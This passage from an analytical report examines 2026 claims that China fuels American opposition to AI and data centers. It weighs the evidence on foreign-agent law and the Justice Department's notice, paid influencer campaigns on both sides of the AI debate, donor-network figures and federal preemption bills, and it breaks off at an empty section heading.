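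Gooden and his colleagues asked the department to look into four things and share the results with Congress:

- whether groups properly disclosed money from sources connected to hostile governments for AI-related advocacy;
- whether any organization campaigning on AI infrastructure or export controls should register as a foreign agent;
- whether nonprofits were hiding foreign influence over technology policy;
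- whether federal agencies needed to coordinate better.

The first request is good because it concerns payments from particular governments. It would leave out Swiss and Danish donors unless investigators connected them to a hostile state. The second is much broader, and fair investigators would have to apply it to both sides. Chip companies also campaign on export controls, and some want to sell more to China.

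The department doesn't appear to have publicly answered either Cotton or Gooden. News of the grand jury investigation of Singham came out on June 29, between the two letters, in *China-based Marxist funding activism now under DOJ investigation* (Crozier, 2026), which cited an unnamed source. The journalist Ken Klippenstein writes in *Feds Think AI Critics Are Foreign Agents* (2026) that a homeland security official had told him the year before that the government was already scrutinizing Singham. If so, the interest in him started before the dispute over data centers, although the timing of the news could suggest that Cotton had prompted the investigation.

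### The September hearing

Lyman told a House Foreign Affairs subcommittee on September 15 that "China has launched complex bot networks and media campaigns" to turn Americans against AI and data centers, according to IANS's *China targets US AI buildout* (2026). His evidence for the bots was X's August announcement of about 200,000 suspected fake accounts from China. Only about 200 of those accounts had posted messages against data centers, and hardly anyone seems to have read the messages. He also repeated his figure of $23.6 billion in delayed or reduced investment.

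He did tell lawmakers not to treat every opponent of data centers as part of a foreign campaign. "Two things can be true at once," he said, calling Americans' concerns genuine. That summarized his research more fairly than Cotton had, though it left open how much of the opposition he would attribute to China.

Matthew Johnson of the Jamestown Foundation, a think tank that studies China and Russia, said that Beijing "cannot simply command" an American activist, journalist or company. He said it has to build relationships, offer access to markets, officials or money, and put pressure on people who resist. If he is right, investigators should expect to find favors and contacts more often than written orders. Such influence is also harder to prosecute, because a person may adopt Beijing's view to protect a business or a visa without being asked.

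The subcommittee's chairman, Bill Huizenga, a Michigan Republican, said he wanted to expose hidden funding without restricting constitutionally protected speech. Sydney Kamlager-Dove, its senior Democrat, agreed that foreign influence deserved scrutiny but wanted Congress to also examine Trump's foreign business relationships and his administration's handling of AI chip exports.

### Who must register as a foreign agent

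The Foreign Agents Registration Act (FARA), which Cotton and Gooden both cited, dates from 1938, when Congress was worried about Nazi propaganda. Its drafters hoped that a "spotlight of pitiless publicity" would deter such propaganda, according to the law firm Caplin & Drysdale. FARA allows lobbying for a foreign government but requires the lobbyist to tell the public who is behind the work. Reason notes that most registered agents today are lobbyists, lawyers and public relations firms working for friendly countries.

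Someone generally has to register if three conditions are met:

1. There is a foreign principal. This can be a government, a political party, a company or a private individual.
2. The person acts as its agent, meaning at its order or request, or under its direction or control.
3. The person does certain kinds of work for it in the United States. The most relevant is "political activities", which include trying to influence American officials or any section of the public on government policy.

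The second condition separates an agent from someone who merely agrees with a foreign government. If a woman in Ohio reads a China Daily article about electricity bills, finds it convincing and campaigns for a moratorium, she doesn't have to register, even if the Chinese government is pleased. She probably has to register if a Chinese consul asks her to organize the campaign and she does it for him.

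The consul paid her nothing, but an unpaid person can still be an agent, according to King & Spalding's *Foreign Agents Registration Act Enforcement in the Twenty-First Century*. Covington's *FARA* (2026), another law firm's guide, warns that "request" is broad and that the department looks for signs of agency even without a contract. A person can also become an agent by acting for an American group that a foreign principal supervises or largely funds. But a foreign grant doesn't by itself make the recipient an agent, because the government still has to show that the group was acting for someone else.

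The April panel is a poor fit for FARA because the known request came from Sanders, an American senator, who invited the two scholars. To bring a case over the event, prosecutors would need evidence that someone in China had asked Sanders or his staff to hold it, and the letters contain none.

Prosecutors might treat Singham himself as a foreign principal. He is an American who lives in Shanghai, and a person outside the United States can be a foreign principal unless they are a U.S. citizen whose permanent home is in the country. An American nonprofit that campaigned at his request might then have to register, even if he had never spoken to a Chinese official. Proving that Singham directed the group would not prove that he took direction from the Chinese government.

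### Penalties and proof

According to King & Spalding, registered agents must file reports every six months, label the material they distribute for the foreign principal and send copies to the government within 48 hours. Willfully failing to register can lead to five years in prison and a $250,000 fine. The department can also sue to make someone register.

A second law, Section 951, carries a maximum sentence of ten years. It covers people who act in the United States for a foreign government or its officials without notifying the attorney general, and prosecutors mostly use it against spying and other clandestine work. A private foreign donor can be a principal under FARA but not under Section 951.

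Criminal cases under FARA are hard to win. Zack Smith of the Heritage Foundation told Fox News that prosecutors must prove the accused knew they were breaking the law, which he called "a very high standard". The case of Linda Sun, a former aide to two New York governors, illustrates the difficulty. Prosecutors accused her of acting as an agent of the Chinese government and later added fraud and bribery charges, but her trial ended in a mistrial, as Mayer Brown's *FARA Enforcement in 2025* (2026) recounts. The allegations against her were far more specific than any made against an opponent of data centers.

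The government has also changed its policy on these cases. In February 2025 Attorney General Pam Bondi limited criminal FARA charges to conduct resembling "more traditional espionage", according to Inside Political Law's *Attorney General Issues Memorandum Regarding FARA Criminal Enforcement* (2025). Caplin & Drysdale's *FARA Enforcement Update* describes a presidential memorandum seven months later that made FARA enforcement a priority again for nonprofits and for Americans who live abroad or have close foreign ties, and Singham closely fits that description.

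In August 2026 the Justice Department said it was considering a final rule that would expand FARA exemptions "commonly relied upon by corporations and law firms", according to Covington's *DOJ Signals It Will Move Forward With Significant Revisions to FARA Regulations* (2026). The proposals date from January 2025, so they are not a response to the dispute over AI. But if the rule takes effect while the memorandum remains in force, nonprofits could face closer scrutiny than companies with foreign clients.

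### The limits set by free speech

The First Amendment protects Americans who argue for a policy, even one that a hostile government would like. Congress can require a foreign government's agents to disclose that relationship, but it can't make agreeing with Beijing a crime. A broad disclosure law can still frighten people who aren't foreign agents, because few activists can afford a lawyer to explain whether the law applies to them.

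FARA's history gives them some reason to worry. During the Cold War the government prosecuted the writer W.E.B. Du Bois over his anti-war work, but he was acquitted. Reason (2026) reports that the department once made an American church register for bringing foreign worshippers to an anti-abortion march in Washington. The Committee to Protect Journalists accused the first Trump administration of using the law as a political weapon when it pressed Russian, Chinese and Qatari news outlets to register.

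Courts have nevertheless allowed such prosecutions. In February 2026 a federal judge in New York refused to dismiss FARA charges against a former CIA analyst whom prosecutors accused of secretly helping South Korea. She had argued that criminal enforcement would chill protected speech (Setty, 2026, *NY Judge Rejects 1st Amendment Challenge In FARA Case*). In October the Justice Department agreed to halt the prosecution, so no appeals court will settle the First Amendment question in her case (Law360, *DOJ To Drop Foreign Agent Case Against Ex-CIA Analyst*).

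The closest precedent for prosecuting American activists involves Russia. In 2024, a jury convicted Omali Yeshitela, chair of the African People's Socialist Party, and three others of conspiring to act as agents of the Russian government, but acquitted those charged with actually acting as agents. An appeals court upheld the convictions on August 5, 2026, according to *US court upholds 'Foreign Agents Registration' law conviction* (2026) in The Militant, a socialist newspaper. The charge concerned Section 951, although the article calls this a FARA case. Caplin & Drysdale warn that people often confuse the two laws.

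Prosecutors won that case with evidence that the activists had agreed to act for Moscow, not by showing that they held pro-Russian opinions. The Justice Department's *U.S. Citizens Convicted of Conspiring to Act as Illegal Agents* dates the agreement to at least May 2015 for three of the defendants. A similar case against opponents of data centers would need evidence of an agreement with Beijing.

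### The Justice Department's September notice

On September 16, 2026, the day after Lyman testified, the department published a warning about the liability of unregistered foreign agents. A Just Security podcast with the former government lawyers David Aaron and Adam Hickey, *What's Behind the Justice Department's FARA Announcement?* (2026), described the warning as "unusual".

Klippenstein gave the most alarming account. He wrote that the administration had "declared war" on opponents of AI and was threatening people with criminal liability if they "further the propaganda or other goals of a foreign power". He said anyone who did so in any public activity, even a demonstration, had to notify the government or risk arrest.

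Such a rule would contradict the law. Under FARA and Section 951, the government has to show that a person acted for a foreign principal or government, not just that they furthered its goals. A protester against data centers, for example, may further a Chinese goal without knowing about it.

But Klippenstein's summary leaves out the agency requirement, which the department included and which makes its warning consistent with the law. In *DOJ Reminds Public of Penalties for Unregistered Foreign Agents* (2026), the law firm Wiley quotes the department as saying that the duty to disclose applies when a person acts "as an agent of a foreign principal or foreign government". According to the firm, the department also recognizes First Amendment protections in the notice.

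The department's wording is still looser than the statute's. The department says the two laws help stop foreign governments from using covert funding and other deception to "illegally influence public debate, suborn sedition, or interfere with official proceedings". The offense under FARA is failing to disclose, not influencing public debate, which a registered agent may do openly. The department also mentioned demonstrations and the goals of a foreign power, which made it easy to think that a protest could be illegal because of the cause it supports.

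The notice very probably doesn't mention AI. Neither Wiley nor Klippenstein quotes a passage that does. Klippenstein wanted to show that AI critics were the target, so he would surely have quoted a reference to data centers, and he concedes that the department named no specific protests. The Wisconsin Bail Out the People Movement's *The First Amendment belongs to the people, not to the U.S. government* (2026) instead describes the notice as an attack on people who oppose the war on Iran and the blockade of Cuba. Each group saw its own cause in a vague warning, which suggests that the notice could discourage lawful protest well beyond the AI debate.

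### Trump's September posts

Klippenstein bases his case mainly on what Trump wrote that week. On September 14, two days before the notice, Trump posted that there was a "SICK conspiracy going on against AI and Data Centers" and that only China was happy about it. He told "Treasonists" and "Traitors" to beware. In another post he used the phrase "Revolutionaries for a Bad and Evil Cause" for people who warn that AI could destroy the world or say data centers are bad for a neighborhood. On September 19 he threatened to use the existing criminal and civil justice system to look for "BAD".

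In June he had said he wasn't worried that China was funding the opposition. OpenAI and X had since exposed fake accounts, but those accounts had reached almost nobody, so they don't justify such a change of tone. The posts don't strictly contradict what he said in June. Saying that China is happy about a movement only claims that the movement serves China's interests, though the word "traitors" implies much more. None of the posts Klippenstein quotes says that Beijing funds or directs the movement.

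A president who calls critics traitors can frighten them whether or not prosecutors follow up. The posts also make it more plausible that officials had AI in mind when they wrote the notice. But the timing doesn't prove this, because the war with Iran gave officials another reason to warn about foreign agents, and no public document explains who asked for the notice or why.

### Charges and findings by December

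On December 1 the Justice Department announced that a grand jury had charged a Chinese citizen with acting as an unregistered foreign agent and lying to federal agents. Customs officers had encountered her at Detroit's airport in September, according to the department's *Chinese 'Businesswoman' Indicted on Charges of Acting as a Foreign Agent* (2026). The department's summary of the charges doesn't connect her to AI or data centers, so the indictment shouldn't count as support for Cotton's theory.

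The investigation of Singham could still lead to charges. Grand juries work in secret, and prosecutors often spend years reviewing financial records, so five months without an announcement is only weak evidence that they won't bring charges.

The department is less likely to have secretly ordered a group to register. It can do so by letter, but Caplin & Drysdale know of only one such letter that led to neither a registration nor a civil suit. That letter went to AJ+, an affiliate of the Qatari broadcaster Al Jazeera. Registrations and lawsuits are public, so an order against a group that campaigns on data centers or AI safety would probably have become known, unless the department sent it only recently.

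## Paid messages about Chinese AI from industry-backed groups

In early May 2026, a month before House Republicans asked the FBI to look for Chinese influence, Taylor Lorenz reported in WIRED that the advocacy group Build American AI was paying social media influencers to warn people about Chinese AI. The group's director had criticized Sanders for including the two Chinese scholars in his panel. Lorenz knew about the campaign because SM4, the marketing agency running it for the group, had pitched it to her, according to Pixel Envy's *The Proxy Battle Over A.I. Policy Is Brewing*.

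### The offer to influencers

In the campaign's first phase, influencers posted lifestyle videos, such as family routines or productivity tips, and praised American AI. In the second, SM4 wanted them to talk about China. Agencies offered deals such as $5,000 for a single TikTok video. Some influencers accepted, while others were uncomfortable with the focus on China and declined, according to IBTimes UK's *Influencers Reportedly Being Paid to Frame Chinese AI as a Threat*.

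The scripts linked politics to everyday activities like cooking or caring for children. In one sample, the speaker has "just learned" that China is trying hard to beat the United States in AI. The speaker warns that if China succeeds, it could get personal data from "me and my kids" and take American jobs. The script ends, "In the AI innovation race, I'm Team USA!"

China is trying to overtake the United States, but the warnings about family data and jobs are more speculative. Whether a family's data reaches China depends mostly on which apps and services the family uses, though a Chinese lead could make Chinese products more popular. AI could take American jobs no matter which country builds it. The phrase "just learned" is misleading because it makes a sponsor's message sound like the speaker's own discovery.

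Some of the posts were labeled as advertising, but viewers could not always tell who was paying. An SM4 staffer told Lorenz that the aim was to shift public debate subtly by presenting Chinese AI as a serious risk to Americans' safety and well-being.

### Who pays, and what the law requires

Build American AI is tied to Leading the Future, a super PAC that opposes AI regulations it considers a constraint on innovation. A super PAC can raise and spend unlimited sums on elections as long as it doesn't coordinate with candidates, and it must report its donors to the Federal Election Commission. Leading the Future's filings show $125 million from OpenAI's president Greg Brockman, his wife Anna, the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and the firm's founders, according to *Inside the Secretive World of Campaign Ads Funded by AI Super PACs* (Koltai, 2026). Other backers include Palantir co-founder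 Joe Lonsdale, the investor Ron Conway and the AI company Perplexity, according to the Center for AI Safety's *Big Tech Launches $100 Million pro-AI Super PAC*.

A "social welfare" nonprofit, also called a 501(c)(4) after a section of the tax code, can campaign on political issues without publicly naming its donors. Gifts made directly to such a group usually don't appear in public filings, unlike gifts to Leading the Future.

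The rules for paid posts also leave gaps. Federal election law requires a notice of who paid for an ad that urges people to vote for or against a candidate, but that rule doesn't normally cover a video praising American AI. The Federal Trade Commission expects influencers to disclose payment when they endorse a product, but its rules were written for commerce and fit political opinions poorly. Texas adopted rules in 2024 requiring disclosure of paid political posts, after a state official said that at least one business was already paying influencers to shape political debates.

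Voters may know who sponsored an advertisement without knowing the sponsor's purpose. Leading the Future sent $20 million to Think Big, a super PAC aimed at Democratic voters, and $20 million to American Mission, which is aimed at Republicans. Koltai found that one had run an advertisement praising a Utah Democrat for fighting "MAGA", while the other had run one promoting a Texas Republican as a "MAGA warrior". Neither advertisement mentioned AI.

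The rival network also has separate super PACs for Democratic and Republican candidates. Public First Action, which funds them, wants AI safety rules and has received $40 million from Anthropic. (The research agency Public First, which surveyed opinion on data centers, is a different organization.) The super PACs' advertisements also took different positions on Trump depending on the audience, and the ones Koltai describes didn't mention AI either. Public First Action is a 501(c)(4), a type of group that generally doesn't have to disclose its donors, and the public knows about Anthropic's money because Anthropic announced it.

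### The group's public argument

Nathan Leamer, Build American AI's executive director, made the group's case in a May 1 opinion article in the Washington Examiner, *America’s AI doomers are doing Beijing’s work* (2026). He argued that China would gladly take every megawatt of computing that the United States failed to build, and called the moratorium movement "a foreign-policy gift to Beijing". He wanted Congress to override conflicting state rules. The article included his job title but not the names of his group's funders, and it didn't mention paid influencers.

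Leamer relied on the same CGTN, China Daily and Global Times items the Washington Free Beacon had collected before the panel. He wrote that China was "exporting the doomer playbook back at us". The word "back" implies that the arguments came from the United States, which undercuts the idea that Beijing started the opposition.

The chief executive of the American Edge Project, a pro-technology advocacy group, similarly cited the Free Beacon article when he wrote that Beijing "is trying to talk us into handcuffing ourselves", Capelouto reported for Semafor on May 5. The Free Beacon article presented an American economics professor's comment on electricity prices as a sign of Chinese manipulation after China Daily quoted it.

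### China as a scapegoat

Capelouto described the influencer campaign, the attacks on Sanders's panel and the theory about data centers as part of a trend of using China as an "all-purpose bogeyman" to argue against slowing or regulating AI. Samm Sacks told him that Chinese state outlets usually pick up arguments Americans are already having. She also warned that treating everything as a national security issue involving China makes the label meaningless. She wasn't arguing that China is harmless, and Capelouto's article also said that China's technological ambitions can't be dismissed.

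Five weeks later, the Chinese state outlet People's Daily Online gave an example of what she meant. Its *From dark money campaigns to official narratives* (2026) retold Lorenz's story as proof that Americans were exaggerating the Chinese threat. The main facts were right, but the article reported an offer of $5,000 a video as a completed payment, saying influencers "were paid approximately $5,000". It also put Lorenz's paraphrase of one SM4 staffer in quotation marks and attributed it to "insiders". The outlet took a real American dispute and made it sound starker, much as Chinese media did with electricity bills. This does not suggest that Beijing prompted Lorenz to write her article.

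The accusation that outsiders had manufactured public distrust of AI was also older than the theory about China. In November 2025, David Sacks, then Trump's adviser on AI, blamed the distrust on a $1 billion plot by a "Doomer Industrial Complex" of wealthy American donors, according to Fortune (2025). By June 2026, industry groups were telling Axios that China was helping to drive the opposition. The donors and China could both have had some effect, but each theory makes it easy to overlook the reasons people give for their distrust.

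### Posts with a hidden sponsor

Taylor Budowich, who founded the pro-AI group Innovation Council Action, told Axios in June that the "factually dubious" story foreign accounts spread about data centers deserved immediate attention from Congress. In November, a watchdog investigation connected his group to apparently paid posts by Americans.

Model Republic's *Who paid right-wing influencers to promote Nvidia chip sales to China?* identified more than 80 influencers on X who had "likely" taken money to promote articles, mostly favorable to the AI industry. Many of their links passed through a tracking address that Model Republic traced to Urban Legend, an influencer marketing company that pays per click or other action. The article found at least two dozen campaigns about AI. One post was labeled as an ad and mentioned Build American AI, but most of the others showed no sign of payment. Several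 campaigns promoted articles by an adviser to Innovation Council Action.

The tracking links are good evidence that Urban Legend ran the campaigns, but much weaker evidence of who hired it. It would make sense for the adviser's employer to promote his article, but someone else who liked it could also have paid. Urban Legend declined to comment. Model Republic belongs to the Midas Project, a group that scrutinizes AI companies, so it also takes a side in this dispute.

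Some of the promoted articles defended selling Nvidia chips to China. If an American sponsor paid for them, it was promoting a policy that could help Chinese AI developers, without any involvement from Beijing. The accusation of helping China had also appeared in January, when around a dozen conservative influencers posted attacks on a Republican bill that would let Congress block sales of advanced AI chips to American adversaries. One called it "pro-China sabotage disguised as oversight", although the bill would make it harder for China to buy the chips.

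Model Republic's *Right-wing pundits suddenly hate an AI bill* noted that the posts shared phrases and that two contained the same unusual typo, a lowercase L in place of the capital I in "AI". The typo suggests the two posts were copied from a common text, which could have been a paid script or talking points passed among political allies. Model Republic acknowledged that it had no proof of payment.

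### Paid videos about AI safety

AI safety groups also pay people to spread their message. The Future of Life Institute, which Max Tegmark founded, has funded 30 projects to make AI safety content and planned to spend $100,000 a month, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Inside a growing movement warning AI could turn on humanity* (2026). An eight-week fellowship in Berkeley required content creators to devote 60 percent of their output during the program to AI's effects on society.

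The viewing figures of ControlAI, a British nonprofit, show why groups pay creators who already have an audience. The videos on its own YouTube channel in 2025 and 2026 had received just over 8,000 views in total by April, while one paid collaboration got 1.6 million. ControlAI also sponsored an episode of the channel SciShow, which got 1.8 million views. The sponsorship did not change the opinion of the show's Hank Green, who said he personally leaned toward thinking it was "silly to think AI would kill us".

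These groups worry about AI itself, and Build American AI worries about losing to China, but both use trusted personalities to make people more afraid. Some of the safety videos have lurid titles, including one sponsored by ControlAI advertising a "17-Second Trick" that could stop AI from killing the viewer.

### The Bull Moose Project's figures

The Bull Moose Project, a conservative advocacy group, made the matching accusation about money on the safety side. The Bull Moose Project's *The $43 Billion Machine* describes a network of donors around Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and the people behind Anthropic. The group's totals are very large, but they cover much more than AI safety:

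| Figure | What it counts |
|---|---|
| $5.9 billion | Money the donors have already given, for all purposes |
| $3.9 billion | Grants by Moskovitz's organization, Coefficient Giving |
| $611 million | The donors' combined political giving |
| $135 million | Moskovitz's own political donations, all to Democrats |
| $37.8 billion | Public pledges of future giving |

The future pledges make up about 86 percent of the headline figure. Much of that money depends on what Anthropic's founders eventually get for their shares, and a promise to give wealth away doesn't determine how much will go to politics or AI safety.

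Much of the money already given had nothing to do with AI. Coefficient Giving is a major funder of global health and animal welfare, according to Semafor's *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom*. Yet Buzzetti, who runs the Bull Moose Project, wrote in his announcement, *Bull Moose Project Releases New Report on the Pervasive Influence*, that the groups had spent $6 billion "totally in support of Democrats and left-wing causes". The report's summary also says that 99.8 percent of the whole network's political giving went to Democrats, but the announcement applies that percentage only to donations by Anthropic's founders, board and employees.

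Critics of data center opponents made the same mistake with the $2 billion from European donors, when they counted grants for many purposes as spending on one campaign. The Bull Moose Project has a reasonable point, since a few rich people pay for a large share of AI safety advocacy and their political donations lean heavily toward one party. But $611 million is about a tenth of the money already given, and even that covers politics in general.

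The New York Post publicized the findings and quoted Leamer, who complained of a "huge ecosystem pushing AI doomerism with zero regard for the consequences". Pixel Envy noted that the newspaper didn't say who funded Leamer's group. Pixel Envy also reported that the Bull Moose Project shares an address and financial connections with the Conservative Partnership Institute, which Trump's former chief of staff oversees. It called the report's page on "the China connection" fairly weak.

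### One standard for both sides

The same questions apply to these campaigns and the Chinese ones: whether the audience could see the sponsor, whether the content was true, and who directed it.

| Messages | Could the audience see the sponsor? | Was the content true? | Who directed it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Build American AI's influencer videos | Not always, even when labeled as ads | Real competition, speculative warnings | Build American AI, through SM4 |
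| Posts with Urban Legend links | Usually not | Varied by article | Probably Urban Legend's clients, mostly unidentified |
| Fake accounts found by OpenAI and X | No, and the accounts hid who ran them | Often real price news, with a one-sided explanation | Probably a contractor with provincial government clients |
| Chinese state media on data centers | Yes | Mostly accurate but selective | State or party outlets |

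The evidence that Build American AI directed paid messages is stronger than any evidence critics have produced that Beijing directs American opponents of data centers. Lorenz had an agency's offer, a price, a script and a staffer's explanation of the aim. Nobody has published anything similar that connects a Chinese official to an American activist.

The Chinese accounts were more deceptive than the paid influencers, who were real people who could refuse the work and whose followers could question them. The Chinese operators made up American personas. But the American campaigns probably reached far more people. Build American AI had announced a $10 million campaign for a uniform national AI policy, and a tenth of that would buy 200 videos at $5,000 each. X found the same number of Chinese accounts posting about AI and energy, but the influencers already had followers.

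### What differs when the money is foreign

Even if two posts are equally misleading, it matters whether an American company or a foreign government paid for them. Americans have a right to argue about their own laws, including for selfish reasons, and they have to live with the results. A foreign government has no such right and may want the United States to fail. Federal law reflects this difference by limiting foreign election spending and requiring foreign agents to register.

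But "foreign" covers very different sponsors. ControlAI, a British nonprofit, openly tries to change American opinion, and so do some of the European foundations that fund environmental groups. People can reasonably want stricter disclosure from all of them, but ControlAI isn't a hostile state, and its money isn't evidence of Chinese involvement.

Secret domestic sponsors are also easier to regulate than foreign ones. Congress could require every paid political post to name its sponsor, and American agencies and influencers who ignored the rule could face fines or lawsuits. A contractor in China running a few hundred fake accounts would have little reason to obey it.

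## Effects on the politics of AI safety

Many accusers wrote about AI safety advocacy and local opposition to data centers as if they were one movement. Leamer's May article in the Washington Examiner, for example, blamed "AI doomers" in its headline but argued mostly against a moratorium on data centers. Sanders made the two easy to confuse by putting both into one bill, but evidence that China promotes one is little help in judging the other.

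### Support for one cause without the other

People who wanted to stop data centers already gave different reasons in December 2025. According to the Center for AI Safety's *Trump's preemption executive order*, Sanders called for a national pause, citing the effects of automation on jobs and democracy, while more than 230 groups demanded a moratorium that month over energy, water and the climate. In that account, neither was mainly worried about machines escaping human control, but Sanders had made this his theme by April 2026.

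Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, wants strict safety rules without a halt. In an essay on November 30, 2026, he asked for mandatory testing of AI models, independent evaluators inside AI companies, and a way to block the training or release of very capable models if their safety had not kept up. But he called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", according to *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (Ortutay, 2026). In a paper six months earlier, Anthropic had said America should not squander its lead in computing power. A halt on new data centers would put that lead at risk.

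Food & Water Watch and many of O'Leary's opponents in Utah want to stop data centers because of water use and other local harms.

Treating AI safety and opposition to data centers as one movement helps critics of AI safety, because most of the evidence of covert Chinese activity concerns data centers. The fake accounts that OpenAI and X described posted about electricity bills and tariffs, which have little to do with safety tests for AI models.

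### Federal preemption

Opponents of AI regulation make two arguments about China. The competition argument is that rules slow American companies down while Chinese companies catch up. The influence argument is that China is behind the demand for rules. The competition argument is much older and requires no evidence about anyone's contacts or funding.

Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* traces it back to at least 2018, when Mark Zuckerberg told senators that restricting innovation in areas such as facial recognition would let Chinese competitors get ahead. In 2024 a website that Andreessen Horowitz paid for warned that SB 1047, a California bill to require safety testing of powerful models, would "let China take the lead on AI". The American Edge Project, which Meta funds, has said much the same about a patchwork of state laws. (Transformer's own main funder is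 Coefficient Giving, the donor organization that Muse blames for much of the AI safety movement.)

David Sacks, who helps lead Trump's council of science and technology advisers, cited competition with China at least twice in the summer of 2026 to argue against AI regulation. In July he used the performance of a Chinese model, Kimi K3, to argue against slowing down. Five weeks earlier, Anthropic had proposed letting the government block the release of advanced models that fail independent safety tests, according to Axios' *Kimi K3's performance bolsters Sacks' case against AI regulation* (2026). In August he wrote that a federal AI regulator would create long queues for approval and "handicap the U.S. relative to China", Fortune (2026) reported. A strong Chinese model is a good reason to think that delay could hurt the U.S., but it doesn't show that safety tests would cause much delay. That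 depends on how quickly the regulator works.

Muse was the main writer to use the influence argument for preemption, though Leamer made a similar case.

Neither argument had produced a federal law by the end of November 2026. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) covers most of the attempts since December 2025. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) covers the June draft.

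| Attempt | What it does or would do | Where it stood in late November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Provision in the annual defense bill, 2025 | Override state AI laws | Dropped in December 2025 |
| Executive Order 14365, December 2025 | Sets up a task force to challenge state AI laws; withholds some broadband money from states | Cannot cancel a state law by itself |
| White House framework, March 2026 | Asks Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard" | A recommendation |
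| Great American AI Act, June 2026 | Override state AI laws for three years | Draft; the FRONTIER Act grew out of it |
| Federal Trade Commission statement, July 2026 | Says a state law gives way where it conflicts with federal regulation | A proposal |
| FRONTIER Act, July 2026 | Bar new state duties for AI developers in three areas | In committee, under revision |

Obernolte and Trahan, who had released the June draft, introduced the FRONTIER Act with two more members of each party, according to *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, 2026). The bill would limit the states in three areas: risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. It would also let the federal government restrict a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk, with fines of up to $10 million per violation per day, according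 to a July summary (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, 2026).

On November 19 Trahan proposed turning the bill's limit on the states into "floor preemption". A floor is a federal minimum that states may exceed, while a ceiling bars them from requiring more. If federal law required companies to report a serious incident within ten days, a state could shorten the deadline to three days under a floor, but not under a ceiling. Amodei also asked for "a floor rather than a ceiling" and wanted states to be able to go further in most areas (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*).

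The leading proposal has therefore become friendlier to state laws since the accusations began, the opposite of what Muse wanted. The accusations may still have had an effect that was outweighed by other events pushing lawmakers toward regulation. In April, the month of Sanders's panel, Anthropic announced Mythos, a model with an unprecedented ability to exploit security flaws in software. *Congress Should Do Something* (Bullock, 2026) describes a "remarkable shift" in the AI debate since then, especially among Trump administration officials. Bullock considered the June draft the best federal safety framework yet proposed, but thought its preemption of state laws would make it do more harm than good.

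The accusations don't seem to have deterred Congress from taking up AI either. On September 16, the day after Lyman told a House subcommittee about Chinese bot networks, *Congress is under pressure to act on AI* (McDaniel, 2026) reported that lawmakers were more willing to regulate AI development, though perhaps not quickly. Democrats take control of the House in January.

States also kept passing AI laws. ABC News' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026) reported in June that they were regulating AI more, six months after the president had warned them not to. Colorado, however, replaced its 2024 AI law with a weaker one in May. The Justice Department and Elon Musk's company xAI were suing over the old law at the time, so litigation is a more likely explanation than fear of seeming to help China.

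Representative Brett Guthrie is well placed to connect preemption with Chinese influence. He asked the FBI about foreign campaigns against American AI, and the FRONTIER Act is before his Energy and Commerce Committee (LegiScan, *FRONTIER Act*, 2026). But he will lose the chairmanship when Democrats take control of the House, probably before the revised bill makes much progress.

Even if the White House succeeds in preempting state AI laws, the effect on data centers might be small. Trump's December order asked his advisers to draft a preemption law that would leave state rules on AI infrastructure intact, the Center for AI Safety reported. Someone who believes that China is stirring up opposition to data centers would therefore need a different reason to support preemption.

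### Contact with Chinese scientists

The evidence is weakest on whether the accusations have reduced contact with Chinese scientists. Universities and senators' offices may well have become more reluctant to invite them, but organizers rarely announce that they have dropped a speaker, and a scientist who fails to get a visa may never learn the real reason. Xue and Zeng joined the April panel by video, so their appearance doesn't show whether they could have traveled to Washington.

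Researchers could count the Chinese speakers at American AI safety events before and after April 2026. A fall would be hard to interpret, since Chinese scientists might also stay away because of trade disputes or pressure from their own government. Messages in which organizers discussed the criticism of Sanders would be better evidence.

Some evidence suggests that American rhetoric affects people in China who want AI safety rules. In the summer of 2025, the China scholar Samm Sacks was at an AI conference in Shanghai when the Trump administration published its AI Action Plan. The plan opens by saying that the United States is in a race to achieve global dominance in AI. According to Transformer, a Chinese participant told her meeting that this made it very hard for people in China to argue for safety guardrails.

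This is one remark, made nine months before the panel, but the mechanism is believable. Officials in Beijing are less likely to accept limits on Chinese companies if they think Americans will use the delay to pull ahead. American claims that AI safety is a Chinese plot could make this worse by suggesting that Washington sees safety proposals as weapons. The accusation would then weaken the Chinese experts most likely to support limits on their own country's AI.

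### Safety groups and rivalry with China

Several AI safety groups sound tough on China. Fear of the accusation might push a group to sound tougher, but these groups mostly held their positions before the dispute.

In the week of the panel, Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI told Axios that the Chinese Communist Party was an adversary. In June, when asked about the Obernolte–Trahan draft, he said "the states should continue to lead on AI protections", according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*. Steinhauser is therefore hostile to the Chinese government but supports the kind of state laws that Muse traces to "Beijing-aligned framings".

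Anthropic's May paper on competition with China, which said that America should avoid making it "easier for the CCP to catch up", appeared soon after the accusations, but Amodei had endorsed a similar policy in 2024. He wanted a group of allied countries to build AI quickly, restrict their rivals' access to advanced chips, and then offer authoritarian countries a share of AI's economic benefits in exchange for becoming liberal democracies. ChinAI's *Anthropic's Dogma on US-China AI Competition* complains that the company's writing on China shows an "infallible faith in a set of unquestioned beliefs". Fair or not, that criticism fits poorly with the accusation that Anthropic is aligned with Beijing.

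Coefficient Giving's funding of the RAND Corporation and Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology is a bigger problem for Muse's theory. Transformer cites a WIRED report that several people who had overlapped at the Georgetown center and the White House science office did key work on the 2022 American controls on chip exports to China. Those controls have probably hindered Chinese AI developers more than any other American policy. A donor network that served Beijing would be unlikely to have funded the research center where some of the controls' designers worked.

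The accusations may still have led some groups to avoid Sanders. Showing this would require evidence such as an internal message or an explanation for a declined invitation, because a group that courts Republicans already has reasons to keep its distance from a socialist senator. It would also be suggestive if a group began talking about rivalry with China only after April 2026, but this isn't true of Steinhauser or Amodei.

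### Divisions within both parties

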